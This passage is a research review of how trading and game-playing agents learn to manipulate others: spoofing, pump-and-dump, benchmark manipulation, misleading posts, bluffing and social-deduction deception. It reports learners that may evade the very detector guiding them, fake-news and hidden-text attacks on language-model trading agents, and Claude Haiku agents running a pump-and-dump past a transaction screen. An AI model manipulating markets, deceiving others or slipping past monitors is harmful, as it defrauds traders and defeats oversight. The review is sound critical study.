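García Arenas checked six stocks (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) at time steps of half a second, one second and five seconds. Assuming that large orders always tip the book, the conditions on fill chances held in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was Microsoft at half a second, where the two fill chances were not close enough. For most stocks, the condition on tipping still held when large orders failed up to 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, the limit was only 4% to 20%, because their books rarely move from one state to another on their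 own.

The algorithm in García Arenas's model has to discover the sequence for itself, whereas Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang built manipulation into their trader's options. But García Arenas's algorithm can choose a large order whose only advantage over a small one is that it unbalances the order book. The two orders have the same chance of filling and earn the same amount if they do. García Arenas acknowledges that a market maker with no interest in manipulation would never choose the large order.

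### The effects of risk tolerance and the spread

The more willing a market maker is to hold inventory, the more often manipulation is its best strategy. A large buy order meant to mislead others might fill, leaving a trader that needs to sell with even more inventory. If the trader's aversion to holding inventory, α, is high enough, that risk always outweighs the benefit of skewing the order book, and an optimal learner never manipulates.

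Risk tolerance also affects whether the market maker benefits when its false order fills. García Arenas compared the two outcomes for a market maker holding two units of Amazon or Cisco in a sell-heavy book. At the lowest values of α, it did better if the large buy order filled, because it had bought at the bid and had a good chance of selling at the ask. At higher values within the manipulative range, it did better if the order went unfilled, as in ordinary spoofing.

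Narrower spreads reduce the incentive to place misleading orders. As the spread approaches zero, limit orders earn almost nothing, and a market maker can sell unwanted shares with market orders at almost no cost. In the limit of zero spread, an optimal learner does not manipulate.

Manipulation also appeared in numerical versions of the model with a fixed closing time, a trend in the price, several price levels, or large orders that could fill for two units.

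### Two learning market makers

Competition could make manipulation harder, since one trader's false buy order might cancel the effect of another's false sell order. García Arenas simulated two market makers, one ten times as averse to holding inventory as the other. Each algorithm could see the order book and its own inventory but not the other's inventory. A single large order unbalanced the order book, but two large orders on opposite sides did not.

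In one experiment, García Arenas had two market-making algorithms each learn as if it were alone, then trade in the same market. With Amazon's figures, half-second steps and four units of inventory each, the more cautious algorithm averaged 16.2 manipulative sequences in 50 steps, and the other averaged 18.3. The two then continued learning together by Q-learning until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 steps. Afterwards, the cautious one averaged only 1.2 sequences, while the other still averaged 15.2.

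García Arenas describes this as coordination, in which the cautious market maker trades on the imbalance that the other's orders create. The algorithms exchanged no messages. Each adjusted to an order book that both were affecting, and large orders that offset each other brought no benefit. When both started with no inventory, each still manipulated often, averaging 21.3 and 32.1 sequences.

The thesis also compares these counts with each market maker's counts when trading alone. The columns for the lone traders appear to be in the wrong order, since two different traders have almost identical counts in every row. This makes it hard to tell from the comparison whether a second learner increases manipulation overall.

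### When the designer supplies the manipulative actions

Learning to manipulate is much easier if the designer provides the manipulative actions, as in an older model. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represents an investor's progress as movement on a small grid. Moving to a neighbouring square means buying or selling a contract, and the goal square is the desired level of growth. A blocked square represents a contract that is hard to trade because too few others are on the opposite side. The investor has a set of honest actions and a matching set of manipulative ones, and a manipulative action moves the obstacle out of the way.

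The researchers gave the program the grid's rules and computed the best action in each square, so the program didn't need to learn by trial and error. When manipulation cost the same as honest trading, it was among the best actions in most squares. From one square, manipulating let the program reach the goal in two moves instead of four. When the researchers raised the cost of every manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, only honest actions were optimal.

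The researchers also tested unreliable manipulation, which moved the obstacle only half the time or one time in ten. Some manipulative actions were still optimal, and the researchers concluded that fines were a better deterrent than unreliability. However, most of these actions were in the same direction as the honest ones, in places where the investor could already trade.

This model has no other traders for the investor to mislead. The obstacle moves according to the model's rules, and the designers chose a grid in which manipulation could be worthwhile. The model can therefore help researchers compare penalties, but it cannot show a learner discovering that its orders affect other people's beliefs.

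### A profit-seeking learner in a simulated market

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested that kind of discovery in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. 500 "zero-intelligence" traders placed random orders around a private estimate of the stock's value, and 500 value traders bought or sold when the market price differed from their own estimate. The remaining ten were fast traders that predicted short-term price movements from imbalances in the order book.

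Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand, partly to check that spoofing could work in this market. The program bought shares, placed large bids just below the best bid, and moved them as the price changed so they would not fill. Once the price rose, it sold its shares and cancelled the bids. The ten order-book traders lost money to this strategy, and the other traders gained slightly.

The simulation recorded which trader placed each order, information that public market data leave out. Byrd divided each trader's record into blocks of 20 actions and labelled a block as spoofing if it came from the spoofing program. Of the roughly 2.6 million blocks, 3.2% were spoofing. Byrd then trained a neural network to score each block from 0 to 1. For each action, the network needed only two inputs, whether the action placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. On blocks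 held back from training, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

The next traders learned by Q-learning. Their reward was the profit from completed trades, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. Their input was a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether they held shares, whether selling now would meet their profit target, and whether they had unfilled orders.

The restricted learner could only buy immediately, sell its holding or do nothing. It could not spoof because it could not leave bids in the order book or cancel them. It made an average profit of $405 a day, and its detector score was practically zero.

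The unconstrained learner could also place bids slightly below the market, cancel them, and replace them when the price moved. Nobody rewarded it for imitating the spoofing program, but its average detector score was 0.755, not far below the 0.842 of a fixed spoofing strategy that used the same actions. It made $61,764 a day at the largest order size, 2,500 shares, and more with smaller orders, reaching $120,997 at 1,500 shares. The learner had rare but very heavy losses, which leads Byrd to suspect that the larger orders sometimes filled by accident.

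The other traders' profits also point to spoofing. At the largest order size, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day, by Byrd's averages. The learner received less than 1% of this. Almost all the rest went to the zero-intelligence and value traders, who did not need to know about the spoofing to gain from it.

### Guiding the learner with a detector

Byrd tried two ways of using the detector to discourage spoofing. Reward shaping reduces the reward for a profitable sale if the recent actions look like spoofing:

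adjusted reward = reward × (1 − detector score)

With a score of 0.9, for example, the learner receives credit for only a tenth of its profit. The alternative, action reranking, does not change the reward. Before each move, it adds each possible action to the recent record, has the detector score the result, and multiplies the action's learned value by one minus the score. The learner then usually picks an action with a high adjusted value. If an action's learned value is negative, a high score makes the action more attractive, because it moves the value towards zero.

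| Trader | Average detector score | Average daily profit | Average daily result for nine of the ten order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Guided by reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Guided by action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The last column leaves out the order-book trader closest to the exchange, which Byrd reports separately. The unconstrained learner's score is an average over all order sizes, while its profit is for the largest size.

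Both guided learners had low detector scores and avoided the unconstrained learner's worst losses. Byrd concludes that they made good profits without learning to spoof. But Byrd judged them with the same detector that had guided them, explicitly defining spoofing as a high score. A learner that misled traders without triggering the detector would therefore count as a success.

The profits give some reason to worry about this. The guided learners made about 50 times as much as the restricted learner, and the order-book traders' losses were nearly 50 times as large. The guided learners may have earned this by using waiting orders legitimately, which the restricted learner could not place. They may also have found forms of spoofing unlike that of the hand-written program that supplied the training examples. A separately built detector, or a test of how the order-book traders' forecasts changed,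 could help distinguish these explanations. Byrd notes that guidance can prevent only behaviour that the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors together.

### What happens when the other traders adapt

Byrd's order-book traders kept using the same kind of forecast no matter how much they lost. García Arenas also assumes a fixed probability that an order fills in each state of the book, but notes in the thesis that these probabilities may change as other traders respond. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when traders can choose whether to rely on the book. Their spoofer follows a fixed strategy instead of learning one.

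Their zero-intelligence traders base their prices on their own estimates of the asset's value. They may accept the best price on offer, but they infer nothing from the other orders. The belief-learning traders use recent orders to estimate whether a price will be accepted. For a buyer considering a bid at price P, the estimate is

chance of success = S / (S + F)

S counts recent bids at P or lower that led to a trade, along with offers to sell at P or lower. F counts recent bids at P or higher that failed, with partial weight for bids that have waited only briefly. The buyer then chooses the price with the highest expected gain, which is the chance of success multiplied by the difference between the asset's value to the buyer and P.

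Suppose S is 6 and F is 2, so the buyer estimates a 75% chance. Ten more unfilled bids at or above that price would raise F to 12 and reduce the estimate to 33%. A higher bid now looks more worthwhile to the buyer, even though no one's willingness to pay has changed. A zero-intelligence trader with the same valuation would keep bidding as before.

The spoofer in these simulations places a buy order for 200 units just below the best bid and moves it whenever the best bid changes. The order books are thin, averaging 12 units on each side in markets with 28 traders and 30 units in markets with 65. The spoofer reacts instantly and always keeps its false order behind a real one, so the false order never fills. It therefore avoids the main risk that the market maker in García Arenas's model has to weigh.

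The researchers first studied markets without a spoofer, looking for stable mixtures of strategies, in which no trader would do better by switching to any other strategy on a list of eleven. The 18 markets differed in how much the asset's value fluctuated and how accurately traders could observe it. Traders used belief learning in all but two. The exceptions were small markets where the value changed sharply and traders already had fairly good information, so they had less to learn from the order book.

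The spoofer then entered the market while everyone else kept the same strategies. Prices rose. In the smaller markets, where all traders together could gain at most about 18,400, the belief learners lost an average of 184 in total gains from trade and the zero-intelligence traders gained 19. In the larger markets, the belief learners lost 238 and the zero-intelligence traders gained 40. Spoofing misled only the traders who learned from the order book, though it also changed the prices everyone else traded at.

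When traders could choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer used belief learning, but some still did because the order book contained enough real information to be worth using. The spoofer therefore still had traders to mislead. The market's total gains were lower than without spoofing, but it still benefited from having some traders who learned from the book.

Wang and colleagues also tried making the belief learners harder to fool. One version ignores orders at the prices where false ones are most likely to appear, and another uses the whole order book but corrects its final bid for the expected bias. They judged each version by how well it resisted spoofing and how well it traded in a market without spoofing, since a trader that ignores suspicious orders may lose real information.

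An exchange can also make the false orders harder to place. Wang and colleagues propose hiding the few best price levels on both sides of the book, so that a spoofer no longer knows exactly where to put an order that will look convincing without being filled. This reduced the harm from spoofing in some market conditions. A spoofer could still send test orders to find the hidden prices, but in the simulations the effort and risk outweighed the gains.

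## How trading agents learn to move prices and post misleading messages

Spoofing relies on large orders that the trader hopes nobody will fill. Traders can also manipulate a market with completed trades or with words. In a pump-and-dump, somebody buys an asset, drives up its price and sells before the price falls back. Either a rumour or heavy buying can raise the price, so a trading agent could learn the scheme even if it can't communicate.

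Heavy buying raises a price in two ways. It uses up the cheapest offers in the order book, leaving only more expensive ones, and it may lead other traders to expect further rises. Only the second works through other traders' beliefs. An agent trained on profit can learn to exploit either effect without distinguishing between them.

### Profiting from one's own effect on the price

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simulated market in which nobody holds any beliefs. The price follows a formula. Buying an amount v in one step moves it permanently, and the buyer also pays a temporary surcharge:

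permanent rise in price = θ × v^δ

surcharge per share = κ × v

Sales have the same effects in the opposite direction. When δ is below 1, a small trade moves the price more per share than a large one. Research on real markets has found this pattern for individual trades.

It can create a dynamic arbitrage, a series of trades that starts and ends with no shares and has a positive expected profit purely because of its own effect on the price. The expected profit is

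−Σ [price change from trade t × total of all later trades] − κ × Σ (trade t)²

In this sum, purchases are positive and sales are negative, so a purchase adds to profit if the trader will be a net seller from then on.

Suppose a trader buys 0.05 four times and then sells 0.2, with θ = 0.0001, δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.0003. Each purchase raises the price by 0.0001 × 0.05^0.1, or about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵.

| Trade | Price before the trade, relative to the start |
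|---|---|
| Buy 0.05 | 0 |
| Buy 0.05 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Buy 0.05 | 14.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Buy 0.05 | 22.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sell 0.2 | 29.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Before surcharges, the trader buys at an average of 11.1 × 10⁻⁵ above the starting price and sells at 29.6 × 10⁻⁵ above it. The difference, multiplied by 0.2, is a gain of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. The surcharges cost 0.0003 × 0.05, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which leaves a profit of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The final sale also pushes the price down, but by then the trader has nothing left to sell.

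If δ were 1, the same trades would gain only 0.25 × 10⁻⁵ from the price movement and lose money overall. Doubling every trade would increase the gain to 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ but quadruple the cost to 6 × 10⁻⁵, so profit would fall slightly.

In a real market, prices may rise after purchases partly because other traders suspect that the buyer knows something. The formula leaves out this reason, so a program that learns to profit from the price increase has learned only how the price moves.

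### Learning the trade from noisy data

Tsaknaki and colleagues then tested whether an RL agent could find profitable trades without knowing the formula. The agent saw only the time, the price and its own holding. It chose how much to buy or sell at each of 20 steps, and a 21st trade closed its position. It trained on 500 simulated episodes.

The researchers compared it with a model-based trader that knew the form of the equations but had to estimate θ, δ and κ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. Random price movements made these estimates poor. In one case, the trader with 500 orders put δ at 0.79 when the true value was 0.1. These are the average profits in test runs, in units of 10⁻⁴:

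| Volatility per step | RL agent, 500 episodes | Model-based, 500 orders | Model-based, 5,000 orders | Optimiser given the true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |
| Medium (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |

At low volatility, the model-based trader beat the RL agent when it had ten times as much data but lost money when it had the same amount. At medium volatility, only the RL agent's average was significantly above zero at the 5% level. The model-based trader with 5,000 orders had a result significantly different from zero in only 5 of 100 repetitions, about as many as expected by chance.

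At high volatility, no method made a reliable profit, not even the optimiser that knew the true values. The RL agent's results had a standard deviation about 40 times their average, so 1,000 test runs were too few to tell whether it had learned anything useful. The researchers based this volatility on Microsoft's share price, so the agent's demonstrable profits came from markets much less noisy than the one matched to real data.

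The training reward also makes the result hard to interpret. As printed in the paper, the reward at each step is

price × amount bought − κ × (amount bought)²

This rewards the agent for buying, even though buying costs money. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and then sold everything, as the rules required. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the agent learned to sell first. Both patterns can be profitable in this market because the price formula treats purchases and sales alike. By the cash-flow formula, 20 purchases of 0.05 followed by one sale of 1 would earn about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, close to the agent's average at low and medium volatility. The reward and the forced final trade may therefore have led the agent to a profitable pattern without the agent learning that the profit came from moving the price.

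### Moving a benchmark

Manipulation can also be profitable when the manipulator loses money on its trades, because many financial contracts pay out according to a benchmark. A benchmark is a reference price or rate, often calculated from data supplied by people with an interest in the result. One such benchmark, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was the subject of a manipulation scandal in 2011.

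Suppose a trader holds contracts that pay 10,000 for each one-point rise in a benchmark. If it loses 200 by buying at poor prices but raises the benchmark by 0.05 points, it makes 500 on the contracts and 300 overall.

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman) simulated benchmark manipulation without a learning agent. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies trained by deep RL, which uses neural networks to choose actions. One manipulator had outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from market transactions. The other traders had no stake in the benchmark and followed zero-intelligence strategies, so they drew no conclusions from the manipulator's actions.

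Manipulation reduced the manipulator's gains from trading, but the profit on its benchmark holdings more than made up for this. The traders' combined gains from the market itself also fell. The total rose when the manipulator's benchmark profit was included, but that profit comes at the expense of whoever holds the other side of its contracts.

This scheme can work without misleading anyone, because the other party to the contract owes the money even if they know that somebody pushed the price. A manipulated benchmark could mislead people who use it to judge an asset's value, but the manipulator's profit in the simulation did not depend on that.

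### Price cycles in a market with a herd

Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, put one large institutional trader in a simulated market with 20,000 small ones. Of the small traders, 70% follow the herd and the rest trade at random. A herding trader's chance of buying depends on the stock's return over the past five days:

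chance of buying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × return))

At the standard herding strength, β = 6, a 5% rise increases this chance from 50% to about 57%.

A small neural network decides how much the large trader buys and sells each day. The researchers trained it with an evolutionary method that tried 40 versions of it in each of 800 generations and favoured those with the highest final return. This training did not score individual trades, so the agent's effective horizon was the full 2,000 trading days.

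The trained agent repeated a four-part cycle:

1. It bought heavily for about 26 days.
2. For about 38 days, it bought and sold at the same time, a practice known as wash trading.
3. It sold its shares over about 130 days.
4. It waited about 28 days before starting again.

The agent completed 8–11 cycles in each of 20 test runs, with an average return of 37.7%. A trader that bought as fast as possible and never sold lost 33.4%, because the price tends to return to a fixed value.

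The herd seems to contribute little to this price cycle, even though the cycle looks like a repeated pump-and-dump at the herd's expense. In the standard version of the model, a scaling factor shrinks the herd's demand, leaving the large trader's about 140 times greater. Zhou and colleagues also reduced the market to two equations, one for the price and one for the large trader's holding. When they removed the herd from this reduced model, the size of the price cycle fell only from 2.27% to 2.17%.

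The cycle in the reduced model therefore exploits how the price responds to demand, not the beliefs of a crowd. The price responds to the square root of net demand, and when the researchers made the response proportional to demand, sustained cycles disappeared. Wash trading doesn't depend on beliefs in this market either. In real markets it can mislead people by making a stock look more heavily traded than it is, but here a rule raises the price whatever anyone thinks. Turning off that rule slightly increased the trained agent's average return, from 36.7% to 39.7%.

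The evidence from the full simulation is less direct. The researchers retrained the agent at herding strengths from 2 to 12, and its average return stayed between 41% and 53% with no clear trend. They did not retrain it with herding at zero, and in one passage they still attribute the cycles to feedback between herding and price impact. The reduced model, which replaces the trained network with a simple rule that steers towards a target holding, shows that a cycle can continue without a herd, but not that a learner would discover it or profit from it. Retraining the agent without the herd would be a more direct check, and removing the audience is a useful general test.

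### When trend followers keep buying

Other traders' beliefs matter more in an earlier simulation, *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020). Its 900 ordinary traders each forecast the stock's return from how far the price is from a fixed fundamental value, how the price has moved recently, and random noise. Each trader weights these factors differently, and the weight on recent price movements can be as high as 100, while the other two are at most 1. The traders use their forecasts to decide what to bid or ask, so the forecasts are beliefs in the sense used here.

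The learner was a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection, recombination and random mutation. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, and each action was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm ran 10,000 candidates for 1,500 generations. In each generation, it kept the 400 most profitable candidates and rebuilt most of the others from pieces of those 400.

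With the best list, the agent bought many shares near the start of trading, which raised the price. It then bought much less, but the price kept climbing. The price was now above the fundamental value, which gave the ordinary traders a reason to expect a fall, but the recent rise gave them a stronger reason to expect more gains. The agent sold to them at higher prices than it had paid.

Mizuta also ran the algorithm in a market where the agent's trades could not affect prices. There, the agent mostly bought shares because they were cheap relative to their fundamental value, and it did not manipulate the market. Developers commonly test trading programs under the same condition, by calculating what the programs would have earned at historical prices. Mizuta argues that a program trained on historical prices cannot learn that moving the price is profitable, because those prices never respond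 to its trades.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of beliefs, since fixing the prices removes both the direct effect of the agent's purchases and the trend followers' reaction. The price kept rising after the agent had slowed its buying, which is better evidence that beliefs played a role. A simulation without the trend followers could test this explanation more directly.

Every candidate also faced the same traders with the same random numbers, so the algorithm was choosing a sequence of trades for one fixed set of conditions. The agent whose trades could not move prices also faced fixed conditions and did not manipulate, so those conditions alone cannot explain the manipulation. Mizuta ran the full experiment only once, arguing that one success is enough to show that such learning is possible, but a single run provides little evidence of how often it would happen.

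### Choosing the tone of a post

Unlike a purchase, which can move the price even if nobody learns anything from it, a social media post has no effect unless somebody reads it. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave an RL trading agent a way to post. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how much stock to buy or sell and set the tone of a post on a scale from −1 to 1. A program turned the tone into words such as "extremely negative", and Meta's Llama 3.2 language model wrote a post in that tone about recent orders.

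The audience was a single trader that acted about once a minute. It sampled recent posts, had a second language model label each one positive, neutral or negative, and traded on the assumption that the price would follow the prevailing mood. Most posts in its feed came from simulated analysts and traders. The market replayed real Nasdaq orders from five days for eight stocks and one fund, and added both traders' orders to them.

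The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its holdings. Nobody told it what the second number did or rewarded it for a particular tone. Training could therefore favour a tone only if it tended to come before higher profits, much as the seller in the earlier example came to prefer its false signal. The agent also had no control over the facts in its posts, and Llama invented some of them. One post accused somebody of attempting a pump-and-dump and described a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened.

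The agent made an average of about $533 a day without posts and about $803 with them, an increase of 50%. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the reader into making trades that benefited the agent.

### How strong is the evidence for the 50% gain?

The agent's daily profits varied widely. Without posts, their standard deviation was above $1,600 for six of the nine securities, and often close to $2,000 or more. Each condition had 20 trials per security, or 180 in total. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the $270 increase would be about $197, and chance alone would produce a difference of at least $270 in either direction about one time in six.

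Average profit rose for seven of the nine securities. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, at least seven would rise by chance about 9% of the time. Securities traded on the same days also tend to move together, which makes the count weaker evidence than it looks. The median rose for eight of the nine, which is somewhat more encouraging. The two conditions appear to have used the same days, so comparing them day by day could remove much of the variation, but Byrd does not report such a comparison.

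The averages also changed a lot without posts. For Tesla, the agent made $164 a day trading without the reader and $826 after Byrd added the reader but no posts. This was a larger change than the posts later produced in eight of the nine securities. The reader's trades may have caused part of that rise, but the averages for AMD and Nvidia fell by hundreds of dollars at the same step.

All these profits come from the trading period the agent had trained on. In a separate test without the reader, the agent averaged more than $500 in profit in the hour it had trained on but only about $20 in a later half-hour. Nobody knows whether its choice of tone would have helped in a period it hadn't seen.

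The reader's losses also explain little of the gain, since they rose only from about $17 to about $20 a day while the agent's profit rose by $270. The agent could have earned the rest from the replayed orders, if the reader's trades moved prices in the agent's favour. But Byrd doesn't report which tone the agent chose before buying or selling, how the reader responded, or how far those responses moved the price. If the gain is real, it probably depends on the reader's beliefs, because the posts could affect the market only by changing them. The profit figures alone don't show that the agent influenced the market this way.

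The reader was also unusually easy to exploit. It followed a fixed rule and kept no record of which posts had been right, so it could not learn to distrust the feed. Byrd suggests replacing it with a learning agent to find out how much manipulation it would take before the reader began ignoring the posts. Even then, some readers might keep using a feed that carried some useful information, as some traders kept using the spoofed order book in the simulations by Wang and colleagues.

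### Trading agents that read the news

More sophisticated readers, such as trading agents built from language models, can be misled too. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review attacks on these agents in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. In one study, researchers used lookalike letters and hidden text to alter headlines on a single day, which reduced the agents' annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points. In another, a program called AutoRedTrader wrote fake financial news and revised it based on the agent's reactions. Of its fake stories, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

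AutoRedTrader learned what would mislead its reader, but its designers built it to do that. A profit-seeking agent would first have to discover that misleading others is profitable. Many of the readers in these experiments changed their trades in response to false text, so such an agent could find a susceptible audience.

Language models can also play every part in a pump-and-dump. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 trade and exchange messages on a virtual market. They told one agent to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan its exit, and they told the small investors to rely on confident posts. The idea for the scheme came from these instructions, but the agents improvised much of it, including their wording and timing. In one run that the researchers reconstructed in detail, the token's creator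 coordinated in private, made public claims about the token and repeatedly tried to sell. A program that screened each transaction blocked several attempts but let a later one through, and the creator's token balance then changed.

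## How agents learn to bluff and persuade in games

Most of the traders misled in the simulations so far followed fixed rules and had no reason to expect false signals. Competent poker players, by contrast, know that a bet may be a bluff, yet bluffing still works against them. A bluff influences what the other player concludes about hidden cards within a single play of the game, whereas opponent shaping changes what other players learn over a longer period.

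### Bluffing with three cards

Kuhn's 1950 paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* describes a game small enough to show exactly how this works. The deck has three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Two players each put in one unit and draw a card. The first player can bet another unit or pass. After a bet, the second player can call by matching it, or fold and lose the unit already paid. After a pass, the second player can bet, and the first then calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

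Some choices are obvious, such as never calling with a 1 and always calling with a 3. The difficult ones are when to bet with a 1 and whether to call with a 2. In Kuhn's solution, the first player never opens with a bet when holding a 2, but does so with probability α when holding a 1 and 3α when holding a 3, where α can be any value from 0 to 1/3.

Suppose the second player holds the 2 and faces a bet. The bettor was equally likely to draw the 1 or the 3, so the chance that the bet is a bluff is

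α / (α + 3α) = 1/4

| Bettor's card | Share of these bets | Result of folding | Result of calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a bluff) | 1/4 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | | −1 | −1 |

Calling and folding lose the same amount on average, so the second player cannot gain by favouring either. In the solution, this player calls with the 2 one third of the time, which makes the first player indifferent between bluffing and passing with the 1. A bluff with the 1 loses 2 against the 3. Against the 2, it wins 1 two thirds of the time and loses 2 one third of the time, for an average of 0. Overall, bluffing loses 1 on average, the same as passing.

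These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The first player could avoid bluffing by setting α to 0, but would then never open with a bet on the 3 either. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which includes betting a third of the time when holding the 1 after the first player passes.

The caller here correctly believes that one bet in four is a bluff, so the caller makes no systematic error, unlike a spoofed trader, who overestimates demand. Folding to a bluff is a mistake only in hindsight. Even though the caller isn't gullible, a successful bluff counts as deception under the definition that Kenton and colleagues adapted from biology. The fold benefits the bettor, and it would have been right if the bettor had held the 3.

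Bluffing requires the right stakes, and it disappeared when Kuhn doubled the bet to two units. Compared with passing, bluffing with the 1 then gains two units if the opponent holds the 2 and folds, and loses two more units if the opponent holds the 3. The two cards are equally likely, so bluffing can at best break even.

### Learning to bluff through self-play

A program can learn to bluff by playing against copies of itself, with its winnings as the only reward. Suppose the copy that plays second always folds the 2. Betting the 1 then loses half a unit on average, while passing loses one unit, so the first copy learns to bluff. Once more than a quarter of the first copy's bets are bluffs, calling with the 2 becomes better than folding, and the second copy learns to call. When the second copy calls with the 2 more than a third of the time, bluffing becomes worse than passing, and the first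 copy bluffs less.

Many researchers doubted that ordinary RL could settle near an equilibrium in this way, and they developed specialised methods for games with hidden information. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in over 7,000 training runs on five large games. It measured exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against a strategy, and found that the specialised methods did no better than ordinary RL.

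The poker programs DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, published between 2017 and 2019, also approximated equilibria. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem* that such programs treat each hand as a separate encounter. They protect themselves against every opponent but do not look for a particular opponent's weaknesses.

Murgoci and colleagues trained a poker agent to exploit weaknesses in its opponents' play. It sees the earlier hands against its current opponent, and it trained against both past versions of itself and deliberately flawed players. In Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand against the flawed players it had trained with, while an agent trained only by self-play won about 0.03. Against unfamiliar flawed players, its average gain was close to zero in Kuhn poker, but its advantage carried over in Leduc Hold'em, a somewhat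 larger game. These figures cover every way of exploiting weak play, not just bluffing.

### Paying agents for influence

In poker, influence earns reward only if it helps win chips. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid for influence itself. They added a bonus to the agent's game reward:

influence of agent k = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ Σ p(aⱼ | ã, s) × p(ã | s) ]

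The first term inside the brackets is the probability of each action by another agent, j, given what agent k actually did in situation s. The second is the counterfactual average of j's probabilities under each action ã that k might have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the outer sum adds this up over all other agents.

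For example, suppose another agent goes north 90% of the time if k moves and 10% of the time if k stays still, and k does each equally often. The counterfactual average is 50%. When k moves, its bonus is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the other agent ignored k, the bonus would be zero. The formula does not depend on whether the change helps the other agent or rests on a true belief.

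The researchers tested the bonus in two games where five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and in Harvest they stop growing back if agents pick them too fast. Both games tempt each agent to leave the restraint or the cleaning to others. These are the group's final combined rewards, using the best settings found for each method:

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
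|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Bonus for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Bonus for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Bonus based on the agent's own predictions of others | 392 | 588 |

In one Cleanup run, the agent with the bonus moved only when it was going for an apple. Nobody had designed this as a signal, but other agents could infer from its movements that there were apples they could not see.

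The message experiment gave agents a set of symbols with no fixed meaning. In Cleanup, the best setting rewarded the choice of symbols only for influence, not for collecting apples. Jaques and colleagues argue that this favours useful messages, because the listeners learn from game reward and can ignore a symbol that doesn't help them. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds per game, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

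That argument depends on the listeners having time to learn. Jaques and colleagues note that a lying agent would lose its influence because their agents met repeatedly, but that this might not hold in a single encounter. They also acknowledge that an agent could use its actions to influence others in uncooperative ways.

The bonus doesn't have to work through beliefs either. In a further test, one agent could release another from a box, which would greatly change the other's behavior whatever it believed. The first agent never opened the box with game reward alone, but did so in 88% of runs with the bonus.

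### Rewarding messages that change beliefs

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) rewarded changes in belief more directly. They built a text version of the game Among Us, in which one hidden impostor tries to kill four crewmates as they move between rooms and complete tasks. When a player reports a body, each survivor sends two short messages, and then everyone votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the impostor or finishing their tasks.

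Winning is a weak training signal for conversation. A helpful message may come before a loss, and a useless one before a win. The researchers therefore asked every living crewmate before and after each message whom it would vote for, and recorded the probability it gave to the real impostor. The speaker's reward was

(sum of these probabilities after the message) − (sum before it)

If three crewmates' suspicion of the impostor rose from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 after a crewmate spoke, the speaker earned a reward of 0.6, the sum of the increases. Impostors trained with the sign reversed, so they earned reward for lowering the crewmates' suspicion of them. The crewmates also trained to listen, by predicting who the impostor was from what they had seen and heard.

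Before this training, the language models won less than 20% of games as crewmates, even at 7 billion parameters. RL on game reward raised the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model considerably, and the full method doubled that rate. Most of the second gain came from learning to listen, since the speaking reward added relatively little. When crewmates and impostors then trained against earlier versions of each other, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

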